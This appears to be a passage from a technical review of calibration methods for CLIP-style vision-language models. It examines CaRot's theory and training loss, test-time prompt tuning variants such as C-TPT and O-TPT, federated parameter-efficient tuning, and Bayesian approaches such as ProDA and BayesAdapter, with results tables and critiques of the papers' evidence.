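The error is the average of (h(x) − h₀(x))², where h(x) is the model's predicted probability and h₀ is a well-calibrated reference predictor. There are d image features, and σ_min is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix after each feature is rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Δ is the lowest total error a single predictor could reach on both domains, and the sampling term shrinks as the number of training images grows. A second version of the theorem puts the same limit on a combination of classification error and the sharpness of the predictions, so lowering the right-hand side should help both accuracy and calibration.

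The smallest singular value, σ_min, shrinks as features become more redundant. Two rescaled features with correlation r have singular values 1 + r and 1 − r. If they are uncorrelated, σ_min is 1 and d / σ_min is 2. At a correlation of 0.9, σ_min is 0.1 and d / σ_min is 20. When two features almost always agree on the training images, those images can't show how a predictor behaves when the features disagree, as they may on shifted images.

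The proof has two steps. The first bounds the shifted error by the training-domain error, Δ, and a measure of how much more two predictors can disagree on shifted images than on training images. Computing that measure requires shifted images. The second step replaces the measure with d / σ_min, using a result Dong and Ma published in 2022.

The theorem needs four main assumptions, and CLIP satisfies none of them exactly:

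- There are only two labels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the theorem doesn't cover the confidence of the top class among many.
- The predictor is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Oh and colleagues argue that a linear classifier meets this condition. CLIP's logits do, since each is a weighted sum of image features, but softmax then turns them into probabilities that are no longer such a sum, and the theorem is about probabilities.
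- Each feature has the same distribution on training images and shifted images, and only the relations between features change. This is plausible for the new photographs of ImageNet-V2. For sketches it would require that no single feature is typically higher or lower than for photographs.
- Every pair of features follows a two-dimensional normal distribution. Oh and colleagues concede that real networks don't guarantee this and point to proofs that infinitely wide networks behave as Gaussian processes. But those proofs concern the randomness of a network's initial weights, whereas the theorem needs normality across images in one trained network.

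Even with all four assumptions, the bound would put no real limit on CLIP's error. The singular values of the rescaled covariance matrix average 1, so σ_min can't exceed 1 and d / σ_min is at least d, which is 512 for ViT-B/16. The error on the left is a squared difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1, and the bound holds however badly calibrated the model is. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound looks quite loose.

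The proof also mistakenly applies the triangle inequality to squared differences, where it can fail. The squared difference between 0 and 1 is 1, but going through 0.5 gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Larger constants in the bound would fix this. The choice of h₀ is another weak point, because many predictors are perfectly calibrated, including one that always reports the overall frequency of a label.

The theorem is therefore mainly useful as a source of ideas about what to control, and its support has to come from experiments. Oh and colleagues trained 111 small networks on artificial data with 1,000 features and found that the average of calibration error and 1/σ_min on the training domain correlated strongly with the errors on shifted data. Penalties on these two quantities lowered the ECE on shifted data from 24.8% to 16.0% in the best cases. However, they created the shift by moving the means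 of 400 features and halving another 400, which violates the theorem's assumption of equal feature distributions. The experiment therefore shows a useful correlation in one artificial setting but doesn't test the theorem under its own conditions.

### CaRot's training loss

CaRot adds one term for each quantity in the bound to FLYP's contrastive loss:

loss = contrastive loss + 0.2 · orthogonality penalty + 1.5 · self-distillation loss

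The two halves of the contrastive loss measure how well the model matches each image to its caption in the batch and each caption to its image.

The orthogonality penalty acts on W, the matrix that projects the image encoder's output into the space it shares with text:

orthogonality penalty = ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the columns of W have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the projection can't squash two output features into nearly the same one. It can't remove redundancy that is already present in the encoder's output, but Oh and colleagues found that it did enlarge the smallest singular values.

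Self-distillation trains the model to match a slower copy of itself, the teacher. Both start from pretrained CLIP. Every 500 steps, the teacher's weights move a little towards the model's:

teacher ← m · teacher + (1 − m) · model

where m rises to 0.9 early in training. The loss is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the model's probabilities, again from images to captions and from captions to images. If a batch contains captions for a boxer, a bulldog and an airliner, the teacher might give a boxer's photograph probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. The contrastive loss alone would push the first towards 1. PromptSRC uses the frozen model's predictions in a similar way, but CaRot's teacher learns the task along with the model.

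### Self-distillation does most of the work

| Training loss | ImageNet ECE (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Shifted ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 8.84 | 57.50 | 21.86 |
| + orthogonality | 8.74 | 59.10 | 20.51 |
| + self-distillation | 6.01 | 60.73 | 16.98 |
| + both | 6.34 | 60.11 | 17.62 |
| Contrastive | 6.35 | 59.40 | 18.36 |
| + orthogonality | 6.51 | 59.51 | 18.03 |
| + self-distillation | 5.23 | 62.28 | 7.72 |
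| + both (CaRot) | 4.70 | 62.55 | 7.91 |

Oh and colleagues write that all three components of their method improve accuracy and calibration on shifted images. Their results support this for the contrastive loss and self-distillation, which work much better together than separately. But when self-distillation is used, adding the orthogonality penalty slightly raises ECE on shifted images with either loss. The penalty, which comes from the theorem's more distinctive term, σ_min, therefore contributes almost nothing to calibration under shift.

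The other term in the bound, calibration error on the training domain, doesn't reliably predict calibration error on shifted images either. When Oh and colleagues replaced self-distillation with label smoothing, which softens every training label by the same amount, ECE barely changed on ordinary ImageNet images (from 4.70% to 4.75%) but rose from 7.91% to 12.62% on shifted ones. Lipsum-FT is also better calibrated than CaRot on ordinary images but worse on shifted ones.

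A simpler explanation is that self-distillation lowers confidence on all kinds of images. Raising its weight from 1.0 to 2.0 lowered ECE on ImageNet-A from 16.40% to 10.30%, but raised it from 3.88% to 6.34% on ordinary ImageNet images and from 4.05% to 7.85% on ImageNet-R. Average accuracy changed little. KgCoOp's penalty involves a similar trade-off between trained and new classes. But lower confidence isn't the whole explanation, because adding self-distillation to the contrastive loss also raised accuracy under distribution shift by almost 3 points.

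CaRot is 1.51 points more accurate on shifted images than Lipsum-FT, the best earlier method in the main comparison, and its ECE is 1.23 percentage points lower. Oh and colleagues report no error bars for these results. Compared with the frozen model, CaRot is 4.2 points more accurate, but its ECE is about half a point higher. It is better calibrated than the frozen model on ImageNet-V2 and sketches, but worse calibrated on the other three sets.

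Calibration depends heavily on model size. With the larger ViT-L/14, CaRot's shifted ECE is 7.37%, close to the frozen model's 7.11%, while FLYP's is 14.70%. With a ResNet-50, CaRot's is 17.14%, against 9.55% for the frozen model, and the accuracy gains on shifted images all nearly disappear.

Oh and colleagues also tested on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial damage to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. CaRot had the best accuracy and ECE overall. Its advantage was largest for changes that affect the whole scene, such as snow, fog and brightness, and smaller for fine-grained ones such as JPEG compression. *TRACER* (2026), which presents another fine-tuning method, uses CaRot as a baseline in tests of accuracy and ECE on the same five shifted sets.

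### New classes after FLYP

A classifier trained on a fixed list of classes has no weights for a class outside that list. FLYP can still classify new classes because its tuned text encoder can embed any class name. Wang and colleagues measured FLYP's ECE on the new classes of the 11 standard datasets, before and after distance-aware calibration (DAC). DAC lowers confidence for class names whose embeddings moved away from those of the trained classes during tuning.

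| Dataset | FLYP ECE (%) | FLYP with DAC | CoOp ECE (%) | CoOp with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVCAircraft | 36.52 | 26.84 | 28.44 | 17.38 |
| SUN397 | 21.72 | 19.09 | 13.70 | 4.05 |
| Flowers102 | 20.58 | 19.09 | 18.34 | 10.19 |
| StanfordCars | 19.90 | 15.62 | 12.50 | 5.16 |
| DTD | 12.30 | 6.49 | 26.86 | 10.48 |
| UCF101 | 11.98 | 8.18 | 19.24 | 8.67 |
| ImageNet | 8.42 | 7.19 | 10.69 | 5.67 |
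| EuroSAT | 5.32 | 5.30 | 12.71 | 8.62 |
| Average of all 11 | 13.27 | 10.40 | 13.84 | 7.00 |

FLYP and CoOp have similar averages but differ widely on individual datasets. FLYP is much worse calibrated than CoOp on scenes, cars and aircraft, and much better on textures, human actions and satellite images. It is also better calibrated than the frozen model on satellite images and pets (0.73%).

DAC helped on every dataset, but on scenes it removed only 2.6 points of FLYP's calibration error, compared with 9.7 points of CoOp's. One possible reason is that DAC can't detect changes in the image embeddings. Another is that FLYP changed the class names' embeddings less, which would weaken DAC's correction. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to overfitting on the trained classes. They don't give FLYP's accuracy on new classes, so it isn't clear how much of its ECE comes from wrong answers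 and how much from inflated confidence.

### Training only some of the weights

Some methods fall between prompt learning and full fine-tuning, changing the encoders by training a small number of values. LoRA keeps each pretrained weight matrix fixed and adds a trained correction, the product of two much thinner matrices. DoRA trains the magnitude and direction of the weights separately, and VeRA trains only scaling factors for fixed random matrices. AdaptFormer inserts small modules into the encoder's layers, and LayerNorm tuning changes only the normalization parameters.

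*How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (Singha, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2025) compared these five with prompt learning in federated learning, where clients train on their own images and send only their trained values to a server, which averages them and returns the result. The experiments used ViT-B/16 and gave each client a different mix of classes. The table shows the results, in order of accuracy, for 100 clients on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs.

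| Method | What it trains | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedPGP | Prompts | 71.13 | 9.91 |
| PromptFL (federated CoOp) | Prompts | 72.43 | 9.27 |
| VeRA | Encoder | 72.84 | 10.57 |
| FedPHA | Prompts | 74.23 | 8.91 |
| FedOTP | Prompts | 74.81 | 14.44 |
| LayerNorm | Encoder | 81.33 | 7.41 |
| AdaptFormer | Encoder | 82.64 | 6.98 |
| DoRA | Encoder | 83.18 | 6.88 |
| LoRA | Encoder | 83.70 | 6.70 |

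Singha and colleagues conclude that the choice of weights matters more for calibration than the rule for averaging the clients' updates or the addition of a calibration loss. Three alternatives to ordinary averaging changed LoRA's ECE by at most 0.3 points, and a calibration loss lowered PromptFL's ECE from 9.27% to 8.92%. They also report that federated training damages calibration, since CoOp's ECE was only 1.93% when it trained on all the images in one place.

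Both conclusions are weakened because ECE in the federated setting is computed separately for each client and then averaged. If CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images are split evenly among the 100 clients, each client's ECE is based on about 100 images. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier could then have an ECE of several percent, perhaps close to 10%, by chance. This bias shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, and in the table ECE falls almost steadily as accuracy rises, with FedOTP as the one clear exception. In a second set of results from the same paper, apparently for the same setting, VeRA has 80.95% accuracy and an ECE of 7.72%, which also fits this pattern. LoRA is clearly more accurate than the prompt methods here, but its lower ECE may be mostly a result of that higher accuracy.

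Their theoretical argument has a gap as well. They show that the difference between the probabilities of the federated model and a centrally trained one is at most proportional to

(sensitivity of the logits to the trained weights) · (distance between the two models' trained weights)

Encoder tuning preserves calibration better than prompt learning if this product is smaller for encoder tuning, but the inequality doesn't establish that it is. A federated model could also stay very close to a centrally trained model that is itself miscalibrated.

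Encoder tuning had a much smaller advantage in a test on classes held out of training, with five datasets and 10 clients. ECE was 3.70% for DoRA, 3.91% for LoRA and 4.11% for PromptFL, while LayerNorm tuning (5.17%) and VeRA (5.61%) were worse than PromptFL. DoRA and LoRA were still over 3 points more accurate than PromptFL. The five datasets don't include aircraft, scenes or cars, on which FLYP had three of its four largest errors.

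## Prompts tuned separately on each test image

All the methods so far adapt the model once, on labelled images, and then use it unchanged. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which Manli Shu and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs no labels. It tunes a fresh prompt for every test image, using only that image:

1. Make a batch of 64 versions of the image, consisting of the original and altered copies.
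2. Classify them all with a starting prompt such as "a photo of a", and keep the versions with the most confident predictions.
3. Average the kept predictions and compute the entropy of the average.
4. Change the prompt's vectors by one gradient step that lowers this entropy.
5. Classify the original image with the new prompt, then reset the prompt for the next image.

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

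entropy = −sum over classes c of p(c) · log p(c)

where p(c) is the average probability of class c. The entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability, and highest if all classes are equally likely.

The altered copies do provide some evidence. If the model gives "boxer" a slightly higher probability than "bulldog" on the original photograph, but gives "bulldog" a clearly higher probability on most of the kept copies, the tuning step can change the answer to "bulldog", which may well be right.

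### Higher confidence without new evidence

Entropy keeps falling after the copies agree, just as cross-entropy keeps falling after a model classifies a training image correctly. In the three-breed example, doubling the gaps between the logits lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 and raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.87 without adding any information about the dog.

Cross-entropy at least includes the correct answer. If the logits could move freely, a gradient step on the entropy of a single prediction would change the logit of class c in proportion to

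p(c) · (log p(c) + entropy)

For the three breeds, with original probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, this gives changes of +0.28, −0.14 and −0.14. The entropy step raises the leading breed's logit whether or not that breed is correct. If the second breed were correct, a cross-entropy step would lower the leading breed's logit instead.

Murugesan and colleagues attribute TPT's miscalibration to entropy minimisation, which tends to widen the gap between the winning logit and the others. Keeping only the augmented copies with confident predictions probably worsens it, because their average prediction can be more certain than the original image justifies.

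### Accuracy and calibration error both rise

In 2024, Murugesan and colleagues tested TPT with a ResNet-50 on the 11 standard datasets, using all the classes of each:

| Dataset | Accuracy (%), frozen → TPT | Frozen ECE (%) | TPT ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets | 83.6 → 84.5 | 5.64 | 3.78 |
| StanfordCars | 55.8 → 58.4 | 4.17 | 3.70 |
| Caltech101 | 85.7 → 87.2 | 3.56 | 4.10 |
| Food101 | 74.0 → 75.0 | 2.35 | 5.18 |
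| SUN397 | 58.8 → 61.2 | 3.79 | 9.20 |
| UCF101 | 58.9 → 60.6 | 2.66 | 11.20 |
| ImageNet | 58.2 → 60.7 | 1.90 | 11.34 |
| Flowers102 | 61.7 → 62.8 | 2.10 | 13.66 |
| FGVCAircraft | 15.7 → 17.6 | 6.31 | 15.57 |
| EuroSAT | 23.7 → 28.4 | 14.40 | 21.00 |
| DTD | 40.4 → 42.1 | 8.60 | 25.29 |
| Average | 56.0 → 58.0 | 5.04 | 11.27 |

TPT is more accurate than the frozen model on every dataset, so this increase in ECE must come from confidence rising by more than accuracy did. On ImageNet, the frozen model's average confidence is at most 60%, while TPT's is about 72% if it is overconfident at every confidence level. Higher confidence could also explain the lower ECE on pets and cars if the frozen model is underconfident on those datasets.

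On the four shifted versions of ImageNet, TPT raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 40.6% to 43.9% and its ECE from 7.18% to 17.58%. With ViT-B/16, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 60.9% and ECE from 4.77% to 11.81%.

TPT's effect on calibration also depends on the starting prompt. *C-TPT* reports that, with ViT-B/16, TPT raised average ECE from 5.25% to 18.1% when it started from a CoOp prompt trained on ImageNet, but only from 4.20% to 4.35% when it started from a CoCoOp prompt.

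### C-TPT and the spread of class names

C-TPT came from a comparison of 80 hand-written prompts, some of which were about equally accurate but differed widely in ECE. Among prompts within 3% of the best accuracy on each dataset, those with more dispersed text embeddings had lower ECE. The correlation between dispersion and ECE averaged −0.70 for ResNet-50 and −0.76 for ViT-B/16. For example, "this is a photo of" was well calibrated, while "the nearest shape in this image is" was among the poorly calibrated prompts, whose class-name embeddings clustered together.

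C-TPT therefore adds a spreading term to TPT's loss:

loss = entropy − λ · average distance of the text embeddings from their centre

with λ = 50 on the standard datasets and 20 on shifted images. This needs no labels at test time. But λ was not chosen entirely without them, since the choice relied on accuracy and ECE curves from the validation sets of several datasets.

With ViT-B/16, C-TPT lowered TPT's average ECE from 11.6% to 5.13%, close to the frozen model's 4.43%. It kept most of TPT's gain in accuracy, with 64.8% compared with 65.0% for TPT and 63.7% for the frozen model. On shifted images, C-TPT lowered ECE from 12.0% to 5.82% with ViT-B/16 but only from 16.7% to 12.1% with ResNet-50. C-TPT also had a lower average ECE than TPT had with a temperature fitted on labelled ImageNet images.

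C-TPT is worse calibrated when it starts from other prompts. With ViT-B/16, its ECE was 7.34% starting from "a photo of the cool" and 9.75% starting from the CoOp prompt.

### O-TPT and right angles between names

Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues (2025), in *O-TPT*, object that names can move away from their centre and still lie close to each other. For unit vectors, the average squared distance from the centre is exactly

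1 − (length of the average embedding)²

so it depends only on the average. Suppose four names form two identical pairs that point in opposite directions. Their average is zero and their distance from the centre is 1, the highest possible, although the model can't tell the two names in a pair apart. Four names at right angles to each other have a distance of only 0.87.

O-TPT penalises the similarities between names directly:

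loss = entropy + λ · ‖E·Eᵀ − I‖²

with λ = 18. E is the matrix with one text embedding per row, so E·Eᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair of names, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is the sum of the squared similarities between different names. It is 0 for the four names at right angles and 12 for the two identical pairs. On ImageNet it can't reach zero with ViT-B/16, because 1,000 vectors can't all be at right angles in 512 dimensions.

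To test their objection, Sharifdeen and colleagues split the images of one fine-grained dataset by how similar the class names were after TPT. TPT's ECE was 15.97% for images with more similar names and 9.45% for the rest. O-TPT lowered these figures to 4.75% and 3.80%, and C-TPT to 6.04% and 4.27%. However, TPT was also 16 points less accurate on the first group, so something other than name similarity may have made those images harder to calibrate.

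Over the 11 datasets, O-TPT's ECE averaged 4.21% with ViT-B/16 and 5.45% with ResNet-50, compared with 5.13% and 6.19% for C-TPT. Sharifdeen and colleagues' claim that O-TPT is also better calibrated than the frozen model depends on which baseline figures are used. With the same two backbones, the frozen model's ECE was 4.43% and 5.61% in the C-TPT experiments, slightly higher than O-TPT's, but 3.91% and 5.04% in Murugesan and colleagues' tests, slightly lower than O-TPT's.

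### What range-based scaling adds

Murugesan and colleagues applied their three fixes, which keep each image's logit range close to the frozen model's, to both TPT and C-TPT. The table gives average ECE with ResNet-50; the frozen model's is 5.04%.

| Method | No fix (%) | Normalization (%) | Range penalty (%) | SaLS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 11.27 | 10.57 | 9.58 | 9.26 |
| C-TPT | 6.03 | 5.74 | 5.68 | 4.95 |

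(These averages cover all 11 datasets. The paper prints 6.33% for C-TPT alone and 5.22% with SaLS, both of which leave out ImageNet. For C-TPT with the range penalty, the average and the ImageNet result appear to have changed places.)

SaLS gives every image the frozen model's logit range, yet it removes only 2.0 of the 6.2 points that TPT added to the ECE. On the shifted versions of ImageNet, it removes about 2.2 of 10.4 points, lowering the ECE to 15.41% (the paper reports 16.74%, which doesn't match its four separate results). Growth in the range therefore seems to explain only a small part of TPT's miscalibration. The entropy step can widen the gap between the top logit and the next highest ones with little change to the range.

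C-TPT with SaLS is about as well calibrated as the frozen model and 1.5 points more accurate. But about 70% of the improvement in calibration from SaLS comes from the textures dataset, where ECE fell from 21.38% to 12.92%. ECE rose from 0.87% to 2.55% on cars and from 2.46% to 3.94% on pets, where the frozen model was worse calibrated than C-TPT alone. With ViT-B/16, SaLS lowered C-TPT's average ECE only from 4.81% to 4.48%.

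### Does spreading the names help or harm?

These results seem to contradict Wang, Li and Wei, who found that CoOp spreads the class names apart and blamed the spread for overconfidence on new classes. Part of the apparent conflict arises because the two papers measure spread differently. The two identical pairs above have the lowest possible spread by Wang, Li and Wei's nearest-neighbour distances, but the highest possible by C-TPT's distances from the centre.

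The studies also differ in whether accuracy changes. The comparison of hand-written prompts involves no training, and accuracy stays nearly constant, so differences in ECE must come mostly from confidence. CoOp's training changes both the spread and the accuracy at the same time.

For the hand-written prompts, the two findings could have the same cause. Tightly clustered class names tend to get similar logits, which can leave the model underconfident. Spreading the names out would then raise confidence and lower the ECE, whereas raising the confidence of an already overconfident CoOp prompt would increase the ECE. C-TPT's correlations don't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, so they can't confirm this explanation.

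This doesn't explain TPT, however, which raises confidence even though its class names cluster together in a two-dimensional plot of text embeddings from Caltech101. C-TPT spreads them apart again, and confidence falls. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, TPT's average confidence is about 80% if it is overconfident throughout, while C-TPT's is at most 72%. So more spread doesn't always mean more confidence. A prompt tuned on one image can push the class names' embeddings apart along the direction of that image's embedding, which raises confidence, even as they move closer together overall.

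C-TPT may also work partly by weakening the entropy step. Both methods take a single step with the AdamW optimizer, whose first step changes each trained parameter by about the learning rate, 0.005, regardless of gradient size. The spreading term therefore changes the step's direction but not its size, which leaves less of the step for lowering entropy. Other penalties might then improve calibration too, whether or not they spread the names. Replacing the spreading term with an unrelated penalty of similar strength would test this.

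The most direct comparison is in C-TPT's appendix, where an experiment adds the spreading term to CoOp's training on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Over the 11 datasets, the average distance from the centre rose from 0.54 to 0.71, and average ECE fell from 6.98% to 5.83%. This is weak evidence that spreading helps CoOp, because more than 40% of the improvement came from the cars dataset, and the published CoOp prompt had a lower ECE, 5.52%, in the same paper without the spreading term. The experiment also didn't use the split into trained and new classes, where CoOp's overconfidence is most severe.

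Another result in the appendix supports a step in Wang, Li and Wei's argument, that vectors which spread out the class names they were trained on also spread out other names. When 300 hand-written prompts were ranked by how much they spread out the class names, the ranking on ImageNet closely matched the rankings on other datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.92.

### Successors to C-TPT and O-TPT

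Later methods change the tuning objective or the starting prompt. *D-TPT* (2025) adds an objective that maximises what it calls dimensional entropy. *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead starts from a prompt given "flatness-aware" pretraining, which uses no data. The large difference between starting from CoOp and from CoCoOp suggests that the starting prompt is a sensible thing to change.

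*Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) argues that earlier fixes only partly offset the side effects of minimising entropy because they still minimise it. It also argues that the altered copies dominate TPT's update and that nothing anchors the prediction for the original image. It proposes using the copies, and their confidence, to build a target, then moving the original image's prediction closer to that target. In principle, this can lower confidence as well as raise it.

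*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) adds a form of confidence-based temperature scaling, which can be combined with existing calibration methods. It requires more computation than TPT alone, which already re-encodes every class name for each test image.

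## Bayesian and ensemble approaches to uncertainty

The methods so far all predict from a single fitted prompt, adapter or model. On the Bayesian view, this is the source of the overconfidence. CoOp with 16 vectors trains 8,192 parameters for ViT-B/16, and the satellite split of the standard test has 80 training images. Many prompts could classify those 80 images about equally well and still give different predictions on other images. Training picks one of these prompts, and the confidences from that prompt don't reflect the others.

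A Bayesian method instead uses the posterior, a probability distribution over all the parameter values that remain plausible after training. It averages their predictions:

p(c | x) = average over plausible parameters θ of p(c | x, θ)

Suppose two prompts give the three breeds similarities of 0.28, 0.26 and 0.24, so each predicts the first breed with confidence 0.87. A third prompt swaps the first two similarities and predicts the second breed with the same confidence. Averaging the three sets of probabilities gives 0.62, 0.37 and 0.02, so the confidence falls from 0.87 to 0.62. If all three prompts had predicted the first breed with confidence 0.87, the confidence would have stayed at 0.87.

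Averaging predictions can only lower confidence, because the highest average probability never exceeds the average of the individual confidences. This helps calibrate an overconfident model but makes an underconfident one worse calibrated unless averaging also changes its accuracy.

### ProDA and the average prompt

ProDA (prompt distribution learning) trains a collection of prompts and fits a Gaussian distribution to their text embeddings. In *Prompt Distribution Learning*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2022) chose to model the text encoder's outputs because different descriptions of a class lie close together there, while the encoder's input vectors are widely scattered.

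The ideal loss would be the negative log of the correct class's average probability, but this has no closed form for more than two classes. ProDA therefore minimises an upper limit on it:

loss for one image ≤ log of the sum over classes c of exp(m_c + v_c / 2)

Here m_c is the mean of the difference (logit of c − logit of the correct class) over the distribution, and v_c is its variance. The limit comes from using Jensen's inequality twice (the log of an average is at least the average of the logs). A wrong class that trails the correct one by 2 logits on average, with a variance of 1, counts in the loss as trailing by only 1.5.

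Training can lower this loss by making the prompts agree on the training images, which tends to narrow their distribution. To keep the prompts varied, Lu and colleagues put the class name at the front of a quarter of them, in the middle of another quarter and at the end of the remaining half. They also add a small penalty for similarity between the prompts' embeddings, computed without a class name.

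At test time, ProDA uses only the mean text embedding of each class. This is equivalent to averaging the prompts' logits instead of their probabilities, and it hides much of the disagreement between prompts. Suppose one prompt favours the first of two classes by 6 logits and another favours the second by 2. Their probabilities for the first class are 0.998 and 0.12, which average 0.56. Averaging the logits instead gives a gap of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Lu and colleagues found that the mean worked well and avoided the computation needed for sampling, but their main comparison is of accuracy on trained classes.

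The low ECE measured for ProDA in 2024 on ImageNet's new classes is therefore weak evidence for Bayesian averaging. Differences between implementations may also explain why later measurements were so much worse. According to *Patch-Prompt Aligned Bayesian Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023), ProDA's code had not been released, and at least one research group wrote its own version. That paper proposes random prompts specific to each class and aligns them with image patches. Its method was more accurate than ProDA over trained and new classes on 9 of 11 datasets.

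*ProCAP* (2026) also uses a distribution over prompts only during training. It adds Gaussian noise to the prompt vectors of both encoders and penalises distributions that move far from a simple prior. At test time, it predicts with the means alone. The paper describes this as regularisation rather than "full Bayesian predictive uncertainty".

### Variational prompt learning

*Bayesian Prompt Learning for Image-Language Model Generalization* (Derakhshani, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022) averages predictions. Like CoCoOp, the method adds an image-dependent term r to each learned vector, but it draws r at random from a Gaussian distribution q(r | x). A small network computes the mean and spread of this distribution from the image features.

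The exact posterior is intractable, so they use variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution by maximising a lower limit on the log probability of the correct class y:

log p(y | x) ≥ average over r from q of log p(y | x, r) − KL(q(r | x) ‖ prior)

The prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. The first term rewards prompts that classify the training image correctly. By itself it would tend to shrink q to a single best prompt. The KL divergence counteracts this. For one coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals

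½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

which is 0 when q equals the prior and about 1.8 when μ is 0 and σ has shrunk to 0.1.

At test time, the method draws K values of r, computes the softmax output for each and averages the K outputs. The table gives accuracy on new classes for one training run:

| Dataset | Mean prompt (%) | One sampled prompt (%) | Average over 20 prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 59.9 | 64.5 | 74.8 |
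| DTD | 59.8 | 56.4 | 62.9 |
| UCF101 | 76.5 | 75.6 | 77.1 |
| Flowers102 | 73.5 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| FGVCAircraft | 34.1 | 33.0 | 35.0 |

Averaging predictions over sampled prompts was more accurate than using the mean prompt on all five datasets, by a wide margin on satellite images. Averaging can change a prediction only if the sampled prompts disagree, so the prompt distribution had not collapsed to a point. On satellite images, averaging must have made the model less confident than a typical sampled prompt. Lower confidence and higher accuracy should reduce overconfidence, but Derakhshani and colleagues measured only accuracy.

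Over all 11 datasets, they report an average new-class accuracy of 74.94%, compared with 63.22% for CoOp, 71.69% for CoCoOp and 72.30% for their own version of ProDA. The frozen model reaches about 74.3% in other studies, so the method mostly recovers accuracy that CoOp loses, as KgCoOp does. Average accuracy on the four shifted versions of ImageNet was 60.44%, compared with 59.27% for CoOp. When a prompt trained on ImageNet was applied to ten other datasets, accuracy was 65.95%, compared with 63.88% for CoOp.

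Derakhshani and colleagues also compared the Bayesian method with an ensemble of CoCoOp prompts. The prompts were trained together, each starting from a different hand-written template, and their text embeddings were averaged. On the five datasets in the table, average new-class accuracy was 57.0% for a single CoCoOp prompt, 59.4% for the ensemble and 63.5% for the Bayesian method. On textures, however, the ensemble was nearly 4 points worse than the single prompt. They suggest that its prompts converged on contradictory solutions because nothing in the loss coordinated them. Because the ensemble averages embeddings, it has the same weakness as ProDA's mean, and the comparison doesn't show how well averaging predictions would work.

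### BayesAdapter

BayesAdapter applies variational inference to a linear classifier on CLIP's image features, and Morales-Álvarez and colleagues did measure its calibration. They start from CLAP, whose loss is

cross-entropy + sum over classes c of λ_c · ‖w_c − t_c‖²

where w_c holds the classifier's weights for class c and t_c is the class's frozen text embedding. Minimising this loss gives the single most probable set of weights under a Gaussian prior centred on the frozen embeddings. (The paper gives the prior's variance as 2/λ_c, but the loss corresponds to 1/(2λ_c).) BayesAdapter keeps this kind of prior and estimates a distribution over the weights:

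prior: w_c ~ Normal(t_c, σ₀² · I), with σ₀ = 0.01

approximate posterior: w_c ~ Normal(ω_c, σ_c² · I)

Training adjusts the centre ω_c and the width σ_c for each class to minimise

average cross-entropy over sampled weights + KL(approximate posterior ‖ prior)

For a classifier with D features, the KL term for class c is

½ · [‖ω_c − t_c‖² / σ₀² + D · (σ_c² / σ₀² − 1 − log(σ_c² / σ₀²))]

The first part is the same as CLAP's penalty. The second keeps the width close to the prior's. To classify an image, BayesAdapter samples several sets of weights from the approximate posterior and averages their softmax outputs.

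The table gives ViT-B/16 averages from the tests in which Morales-Álvarez and colleagues also evaluated SaLS, on ordinary images of the trained classes.

| Adapter | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BayesAdapter | 76.42 | 3.84 |
| CrossModal | 75.88 | 3.89 |
| TaskRes | 76.85 | 4.48 |
| CLAP | 76.98 | 5.35 |
| LP++ | 76.00 | 8.35 |

BayesAdapter is clearly better calibrated than CLAP, but its lead over CrossModal, which isn't Bayesian, is only 0.05 percentage points. With ResNet-50, BayesAdapter again has the lowest ECE of the adapters tested, at 4.15%.

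CLAP was underconfident in these tests, so BayesAdapter's improvement over it doesn't support the view that ignoring parameter uncertainty causes overconfidence. Averaging softmax outputs would by itself make an underconfident classifier more underconfident, so BayesAdapter must separate the classes more strongly than CLAP before averaging. This may be because training with random weights rewards larger gaps between classes, which remain despite the noise, or because the two methods differ in how strongly they keep the weights near the frozen embeddings. Training CLAP with the penalty corresponding to σ₀ = 0.01 would help distinguish these explanations.

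BayesAdapter's benefits also seem to grow with the number of training images. With 32 images per class, it was best in accuracy, calibration and coverage at high confidence. Morales-Álvarez and colleagues say that it struggles with one image per class because it has to estimate the widths of its parameter distributions as well as their centres. But the Bayesian argument predicts the largest benefit for very small training sets, because they leave the most parameter values plausible.

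### Accepting only confident predictions

The earlier test of adapters at a required confidence of 99% is an example of selective classification. Coverage is the share of images that pass the threshold. With ViT-B/16, all five adapters in this table were reliable at every level, meaning that the accepted predictions were right at least as often as required. (This is an observed result on test images, not the kind of guarantee that prediction sets offer.)

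| Adapter | Coverage at 99% (%) | At 95% | At 90% | At 85% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesAdapter | 21.9 | 39.9 | 49.1 | 55.1 | 59.8 |
| CrossModal | 17.3 | 34.3 | 43.5 | 49.6 | 54.4 |
| TaskRes | 14.9 | 31.9 | 41.5 | 47.9 | 53.0 |
| CLAP | 12.5 | 29.4 | 39.6 | 46.5 | 51.9 |
| LP++ | 6.0 | 17.9 | 25.8 | 31.4 | 35.9 |

BayesAdapter accepts a larger share of the images than CrossModal at every level, by about 5 to 6 percentage points. At the 99% level, it accepts at least one image from 72% of the classes, compared with 61% for CrossModal and 52% for CLAP. In one run on satellite images with four training images per class, it accepted 10.5% of the test set at the 99% level, while CLAP and LP++ accepted none.

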